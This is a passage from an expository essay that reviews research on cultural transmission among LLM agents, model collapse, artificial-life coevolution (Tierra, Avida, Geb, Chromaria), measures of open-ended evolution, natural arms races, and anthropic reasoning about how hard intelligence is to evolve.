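The ratchet failed because agents rarely added rules that were missing from earlier notes. If a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, but if a rule was missing, the next writer supplied it only 14% of the time. Some rules can be found only by comparing several lives. Writers left out details whose importance was not yet clear, so the next agent had nothing to compare with its own experience. In worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing.

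People may do better than Liu's agents. Liu describes a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next. The chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But the agents met a different layout in every life, so they could not simply pass on a route, and nobody has yet tested people on the agents' worlds.

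*AgentGA* (2026) helps explain why Cook and Liu got different results. It has language-model agents write code for competitions and lets new agents inherit the files of successful ones. A single agent in one long conversation beat 61.2% of human competitors on average. Repeated fresh starts, with nothing inherited, raised this to 65.8%, or 67.3% with more rounds. Adding inheritance raised it to 71.1%, though the evidence for the effect of inheritance alone is less certain. So some of the benefit of generations comes just from starting again. Starting again helps when a long-lived agent gets stuck, as Cook's did, but Liu's single agent kept learning and had the advantage of remembering everything.

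### What repeated copying loses

Copying can also damage what a group already knows. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had language models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text began with a lorry driver fined because his load had fallen off and wrecked a car. After the repeated translations through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter instructions and less random word choice slowed the loss but didn't stop it.

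The changes can also have a direction. In Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, chains of 50 language-model agents rephrased a text, continued it or took inspiration from it. The researchers predicted a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the original:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

Differences between the starting texts survive if $s$ is close to 1, but if it is close to 0, all the chains end up in much the same place, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. The pull toward the attractor was stronger when the instructions left more freedom, and stronger for a text's toxicity than for its length. A long chain can therefore end up reflecting the models' own tendencies more than any information from its first member.

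Similar losses occur when models train on text that earlier models wrote. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained models this way for ten generations and measured how systematically the form of sentences matched their meaning. The measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31. Copying seems to have made the language more regular at first, as it does in chains of human learners, but eventually the language lost necessary distinctions. Keeping a random 70% of the text did not prevent the fall, but keeping the 70% most useful for tasks such as answering questions did. Zhuang's checking had a similar effect.

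Le connects this loss to Henrich's model and to genetic drift. A finite sample of text leaves out some rare words by chance, and the next model can't learn a word that isn't in its training text. Le repeatedly retrained a very simple language model on its own output, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 generations, the training text contained 20% as many of the rare words as at the start. The figure was 49% when 10% of each new training text came from the real book, and 75% when 30% did. When Le kept all the earlier texts as well, no rare words disappeared. Liu's agents also did much better when they could consult the full record. An archive thus lets later generations recover what the latest copy has left out.

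An archive is less useful when the world changes, because a perfect copy can be out of date. Le combines both problems in one formula for the share of knowledge that survives in the long run:

$$q^* = \frac{\phi}{1 - (1 - \phi)\,\sigma\,(1 - u)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the chance that fresh information supplies a given fact in each generation, $\sigma$ is the chance that copying preserves it, and $u$ is the chance that it stops being true. If $\phi$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.95, about 69% of the facts survive in an unchanging world. If a tenth of the facts change each generation, the share falls to 43%. Without fresh information, the share falls to zero in both cases.

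Somebody therefore has to keep finding things out, and copying can discourage this. In a 1988 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, some individuals spend effort learning what currently works, and others avoid that effort by copying. Copying spreads until so few individuals are learning for themselves that copied behavior is often out of date. At that point, copiers do no better than learners, and the population is no better off than if nobody had copied. Le notes that a population can do better if its members copy first, check whether the copy works, and learn for themselves when it doesn't.

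## Would making self-play more like nature be enough?

Artificial life is a field that tries to reproduce features of living things in computers and other artificial media. Since about 1990, its researchers have built systems in which agents inherit traits, live in large populations and die, and no designer writes a reward for them. If these differences from nature are what hold self-play back, such systems should go further than self-play does.

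### Programs that breed

One of the first was Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Its organisms are short programs that share a computer's memory and compete for processor time. Ray wrote the first one by hand. It only copied itself, with occasional mistakes, and nobody scored its descendants. Shorter programs soon appeared that couldn't copy themselves but ran their neighbours' copying instructions instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to these parasites. Nobody had programmed this arms race, but runs of Tierra eventually stopped producing anything very new.

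Avida, a later system, usually gives programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. In a 2003 experiment, researchers rewarded nine operations, with larger rewards for harder ones, and 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest, called EQU. EQU evolved only when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, so they had in effect guided the populations toward it in steps.

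Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, asked whether parasites could replace the ladder. They measured an operation's complexity by how many times a program must use the instruction NAND to perform it, which is once for the simplest operations and five times for EQU. The shortest program for EQU needs nearly 20 instructions that work together. Hosts could get food by performing any of the nine operations, and harder operations earned no more than easier ones. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed the same operation, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

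Every population began with a host that could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest operations, and evolved for about 8,000 generations, counted at that first host's rate of reproduction. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Complexity rose slightly even without parasites, probably because hosts that start near the minimum have little room to become simpler.

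Simple escalation can't explain the difference. A complex operation doesn't protect a host from a parasite that also performs it, and hosts could have switched back and forth between two easy operations forever. What prevented this was that parasites kept their old abilities. Many came to perform four or five operations, while most hosts performed only one. Once parasites covered the easy operations, a host could escape only by finding a new one, which was usually harder. Zaman and colleagues call this the parasite population's memory, and they ran several controls to test it:

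| What the hosts faced | Complexity they reached |
|---|---|
| No parasites | Low |
| A single parasite at a time, chosen because it could infect the latest host, for 50 rounds | No higher than without parasites |
| A fixed mixture of parasites from the middle of an earlier run | Intermediate |
| Parasites from an earlier run, changing as they had changed then | Intermediate |
| Evolving parasites, which the researchers removed halfway | Intermediate |
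| Evolving parasites throughout | Highest |

The second row resembles the simplest kind of self-play, in which each version has only to beat the one before. The third resembles training against a store of old opponents. The results support keeping old opponents, but also suggest that opponents that can respond are better still. The comparison with replayed parasites is a little weaker than it looks, because hosts drove those parasites extinct in 30 runs, compared with 12 runs of ordinary coevolution, and after that the hosts had no parasites to evolve against.

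Coevolution changed the hosts' genomes as well. Mutations that swapped one operation for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. Lineages that could switch quickly were more likely to survive, so selection had indirectly favoured the ability to evolve.

Even so, complexity levelled off. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts and parasites that could already perform EQU, the hosts first escaped the parasites by switching to simpler operations, and average complexity fell to about the level the other runs had risen to. EQU was also the most complex of the nine available operations, so no host could have gone beyond it.

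### How to tell whether evolution has stalled

Whether a system has stopped producing new things depends a good deal on what one counts. The best-known measures are the evolutionary activity statistics that Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed in the 1990s. The researcher first chooses a kind of component, such as genes or species. The activity $a_i(t)$ of a component that is present at time $t$ is the number of time steps for which it has existed so far. The total is

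$$A(t) = \sum_{i \text{ present at } t} a_i(t)$$

The idea is that useful components last, so a growing total is a sign of accumulating success. But the total also rises forever in a world with ten genes that never change, where it equals $10t$. Bedau and his colleagues therefore added a measure of new activity, which counts components that have only recently lasted long enough to look useful. They also ran a "shadow" copy of each system, in which births and deaths happened at the same times but who was born and who died was chosen at random. A component that lasts just as long in the shadow may have been lucky. A stricter version of the test subtracts the shadow's activity from the real activity, component by component.

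de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied both versions to a world in which creatures move around a grid, eat one another and clone themselves. They counted each value of an inherited trait, such as a speed of 3, as a gene. These are the results for the same 20 runs of two million steps:

| Measure | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Total activity keeps growing | 8 (another 8 were unclear) |
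| Total activity keeps growing after subtracting the shadow | 0 |
| Median activity per gene keeps growing after subtracting the shadow | 0 |
| New activity keeps appearing | 0 |

Anyone who used only the first measure could have reported unbounded evolution in 40% of runs. The researchers judged the curves by eye, and they think counting individuals or species instead of genes might change the result.

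Life on Earth passes the original test, with families of organisms in the fossil record as the components. Nobody can run a shadow Earth for comparison, but Bedau and his colleagues argued that they didn't need one, since a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving fossils. That is reasonable, but it means that life on Earth, the system everyone hopes to match, has passed an easier test than artificial systems now face.

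The artificial system with the best results is Geb, a grid world where each agent's genes specify the neural network that controls how it interacts with others. These interactions determine which agents survive and reproduce, so there is no separate score. The agents have evolved to follow, flee, fight and mimic one another. Geb's creator, Channon, writes in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* that it is the only artificial-life system to have passed the stricter test.

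Channon then used a different measure. Any computer has limits, so he asked whether raising the limits always raises the ceiling on complexity, which he measured as the number of different genes that help to build an agent's network. He varied the length $L$ of the world's sides from 10 to 80 cells and the maximum number of neurons $M$ from 20 to 160, with 20 runs for each combination. Raising either limit alone soon stopped helping, but raising both together kept increasing complexity, roughly as

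$$\text{complexity} \approx a + b \min(\log L, \log M)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. (He used a smoothed version of the minimum.)

By this measure Geb has no ceiling within the range Channon tested, but it grows extremely slowly. Each doubling of both limits adds the same small amount, so ten such additions would require a world with sides about 1,000 times as long, room for a million times as many agents, and a limit of 1,000 times as many neurons per agent. The existing runs took years. Channon accepts that matching the complexity of nature in a feasible time will almost certainly require faster growth. He also points out that Geb's behaviour is hard to interpret, so it isn't clear what the additional genes let the agents do. A system can therefore be unbounded by this measure without being a practical way to produce intelligence.

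Newer measures, such as the MODES suite, track change, novelty, diversity and complexity separately. But *TerraLingua* points out that researchers still have to decide in advance what to count, and a truly new development may be something nobody thought to count. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers still don't fully agree on a definition of open-ended evolution.

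### Four proposed conditions

Textbooks often say that evolution needs only variation, heredity and selection. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, argues that these are enough for a limited kind of evolution but not for a continuous supply of creative solutions. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose four further requirements:

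1. *A minimum standard.* Individuals must do something non-trivial before they can reproduce, and the first individual must already be able to do it. On Earth, an organism has to build and maintain a working reproductive system.
2. *New opportunities.* New kinds of individual create new ways of meeting the standard. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before trees.
3. *Choice.* Individuals decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
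4. *Room to grow.* The way genes describe a body puts no limit on its size or complexity.

Ordinary self-play meets these conditions only in part. It has no minimum standard, since training updates a network however badly it played. A rival's new strategy creates new ways to win, but only within the rules of the game. Agents choose their own moves but not their opponents, which the training program selects. The network and the body it controls usually stay the same size throughout training.

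Soros and Stanley tested the second condition in Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures. Each creature starts at the centre and gets one attempt to "plant" itself in a place whose colours resemble its own. If it succeeds, it eventually has offspring, and its body stays where it is, so later creatures can plant on it if their colours match. There are no predators, and no creature has to outdo another to reproduce.

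In the control runs, the creatures couldn't see one another, so only the world's original colours could help them. The researchers ran ten worlds of each kind for 50,000 reproductions and measured how much the creatures' paths varied. In one setting, the average variance was 1,273 when the creatures could see one another and 380 when they couldn't. In the other, it was 1,579 and 625. The populations that could see one another spread and diversified, while the control populations stagnated. Creatures can apparently create opportunities for each other without rivalry, which matters for an argument that gives competition most of the credit.

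This experiment tested only one of the four conditions, so it doesn't show that the four are enough, and Soros and Stanley leave that question open. Preventing the creatures from seeing one another also removed most of the places where they could plant, so some of the difference in their paths follows almost automatically. And 50,000 reproductions are too few to show that the novelty would continue.

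The list is also hard to use as a recipe. The second condition requires new individuals to keep creating new opportunities, but a system that does this without end is already close to being open-ended, and the condition doesn't explain how to build one. The first condition doesn't specify how strict the standard should be. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, treat strictness as a way to control the speed of evolution, and note that little is known about how to use such controls.

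### Starting from random code

Two studies from July 2026 tested some of these ideas. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled 32 grids with 524,288 programs, each made of 32 random bytes, and gave each grid its own mathematical formula to calculate. When two programs met, the computer joined them end to end, ran the result and split it in half again. The experiment had no built-in way to reproduce, so a program spread only if its own code happened to copy itself over its partner. Programs that calculated their grid's formula correctly met others more often.

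Programs that copied themselves appeared in the random code and took over. The first successful type used all 32 bytes for copying, so as it spread, the population could calculate fewer formulas. A more compact type, which had room for calculation, later replaced it. The compact type took over even without the formulas, but the advantage of solving them made this happen sooner. When the researchers removed the instruction that the compact type relied on, the programs evolved a loop that did the same job.

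Populations that worked on one hard formula in isolation consistently failed, even when the researchers rewarded partial progress. Populations reliably solved hard formulas only when the grids were linked by drawing a partner from the whole population in 5% of meetings. Solutions to easy formulas could then spread to other grids and serve as starting points there. Cicala and colleagues make a good case for linked niches over a single fixed goal. But people still chose the 32 formulas, as they had chosen the nine operations in Avida, and a 32-byte program has little room for anything more.

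In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) removed the score completely. The system's 512 agents live on a grid of simulated chemicals, and the program rejects offspring whose genomes would use too much energy to run. Seven of 12 runs kept evolving, but behaviour stopped becoming more complex in all seven.

Sharma then let the agents secrete a chemical into their surroundings, a simple form of niche construction. In the control runs, agents spent the energy needed for secretion, but no chemical appeared. Complexity did not grow in either case, so letting agents change their environment was not enough in this system.

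Letting the agents' networks grow worked better. In one later run, the networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations, while a run capped at 52 nodes stagnated by generation 1,200. This fits the fourth condition, but the evidence is preliminary because the runs used a single random seed. The large network also performed just as well after losing 80% of its connections. Sharma concludes that its abilities were spread throughout the network, though much of the growth could also have been unnecessary.

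Anne and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they evolved battles and wrestling robots. Both sides kept adapting, but the researchers concluded that the algorithm's search spaces were too restricted for truly open-ended discovery.

### How arms races end in nature

A perfect copy of a natural arms race might stop too. Dawkins and Krebs describe four possible endings:

- *Extinction.* One side drives the other out of existence, as some of Avida's hosts did to their parasites.
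- *One side reaches its optimum.* This prevents the other from reaching its own. The places where every snake can eat every newt may be examples.
- *Equilibrium.* Both sides reach a state that small changes can't improve. Flowers and the bees that pollinate them may have done this.
- *Cycles.* The two sides keep changing without ever settling down.

Only the last continues indefinitely, and it doesn't require either side to become more capable. The natural races most like self-play are those between males of one species, and they are not encouraging either. Dawkins and Krebs suggest that such races may help explain why many lineages evolve larger bodies, and even why some die out.

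A long arms race can also leave an obvious weakness in place. Birds that cuckoos exploit are often very good at spotting a cuckoo's egg, yet they will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own. KataGo similarly combines great skill at Go with a blind spot for rings of stones.

The Red Queen hypothesis began in 1973 as the biologist Leigh Van Valen's explanation of a pattern in fossils. Within many groups of organisms, the risk of extinction didn't seem to depend on how long a lineage had already existed. If the risk per million years is a constant $\lambda$, the share of lineages that survive for $t$ million years is

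$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

With a risk of 0.1, for example, about 37% of lineages last ten million years, and 37% of those last another ten million. If adaptation made lineages steadily better at surviving, the older ones should have been safer. Van Valen proposed that their enemies and competitors had improved too. This is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

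Biologists have questioned the pattern, because extinction risk does change with age in some groups. Changes in climate could also produce the pattern without any arms race. Even if Van Valen was right, his hypothesis predicts continual change, not rising intelligence. A parasite can keep changing the molecules on its surface, and its host can keep learning to recognise them, for millions of years without either needing a better brain. Shulman and Bostrom give races between parasites and immune systems as an example of selection that did not increase intelligence.

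Red Queen dynamics don't rule out progress, though. In Avida, hosts had to keep changing to escape their parasites, and they became more complex. In Digital Red Queen, Core War programs under similar pressure became better at fighting a wide range of opponents. Whether such pressure produces progress depends on which escapes remain and whether they require new abilities.

### What our own existence can tell us

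Shulman and Bostrom explain why the fact that intelligence evolved at least once is weaker evidence than it seems that evolution can produce it without extraordinary luck. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in $10^{1000}$, everyone who asks how likely it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. They call this an observation selection effect.

How much we can infer from our existence depends on a disputed question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people come into existence, and if it lands tails, a thousand do. Each wakes in a separate numbered room. You are one of them, and you later learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

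One approach, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were a random member of the people who actually exist. The other adds the self-indication assumption, which favours possibilities in which more people exist, because you are then more likely to be one of them. They give these probabilities for heads:

| Approach | Before you know your room | After you learn that it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
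| Self-sampling alone | 50% | 99% |
| With self-indication | 1% | 50% |

If we accept the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is not extremely rare, because far more observers like us would exist if it were common. It is not evidence that intelligence tends to evolve very quickly, since observers like us live on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve. Our existence would outweigh almost any biological evidence that intelligence is extremely rare, and many people find that too strong a conclusion to draw from the fact that we exist. The same assumption implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does.

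If we use self-sampling alone and compare ourselves only with other intelligent beings, we can learn almost nothing about how hard it was for us to evolve from the fact that we did. Other facts about life on Earth can still help. Our ancestors had to evolve whatever was necessary to produce us, but octopuses didn't have to become clever for us to be here. The last ancestor we share with them lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Since then, octopuses have separately evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately.

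So evolving that much intelligence from a simple nervous system was probably not a fluke. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining explanations. Human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. Or there may be another, very unlikely step between a crow's intelligence and ours. Or the shared ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on, in which case all these animals benefited from the same luck.

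The timing of evolution provides a second clue. Suppose that intelligence requires $n$ steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time $t$ is then roughly proportional to $t^n$. Among the few planets that succeed, the share that do so within the first fraction $f$ of their habitable time is therefore

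$$f^n$$

Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, and the planet may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so $f$ is about 0.8.

| Number of very unlikely steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.001% |

Earth's timing would be surprising if there had been dozens of such steps. More than one is also unlikely, given that timing, to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the difficulty of each step cancels out of the formula, so the timing limits only the number of steps. A single step with odds of one in $10^{1000}$ would fit the evidence.

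The physicist Brandon Carter, who introduced this kind of reasoning, thought the timing suggested that intelligence is hard to evolve. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to how long a planet stays habitable. If it were much shorter, intelligence would probably have appeared here long ago. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, so that most planets with life never produce intelligence.

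Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-indication assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, while the self-sampling assumption gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. Neither result shows that arms races caused intelligence to evolve. The octopus, one of their best examples, evolved among predators and prey, but organisms also kept changing the physical world it evolved in, and its body was the product of several major transitions.
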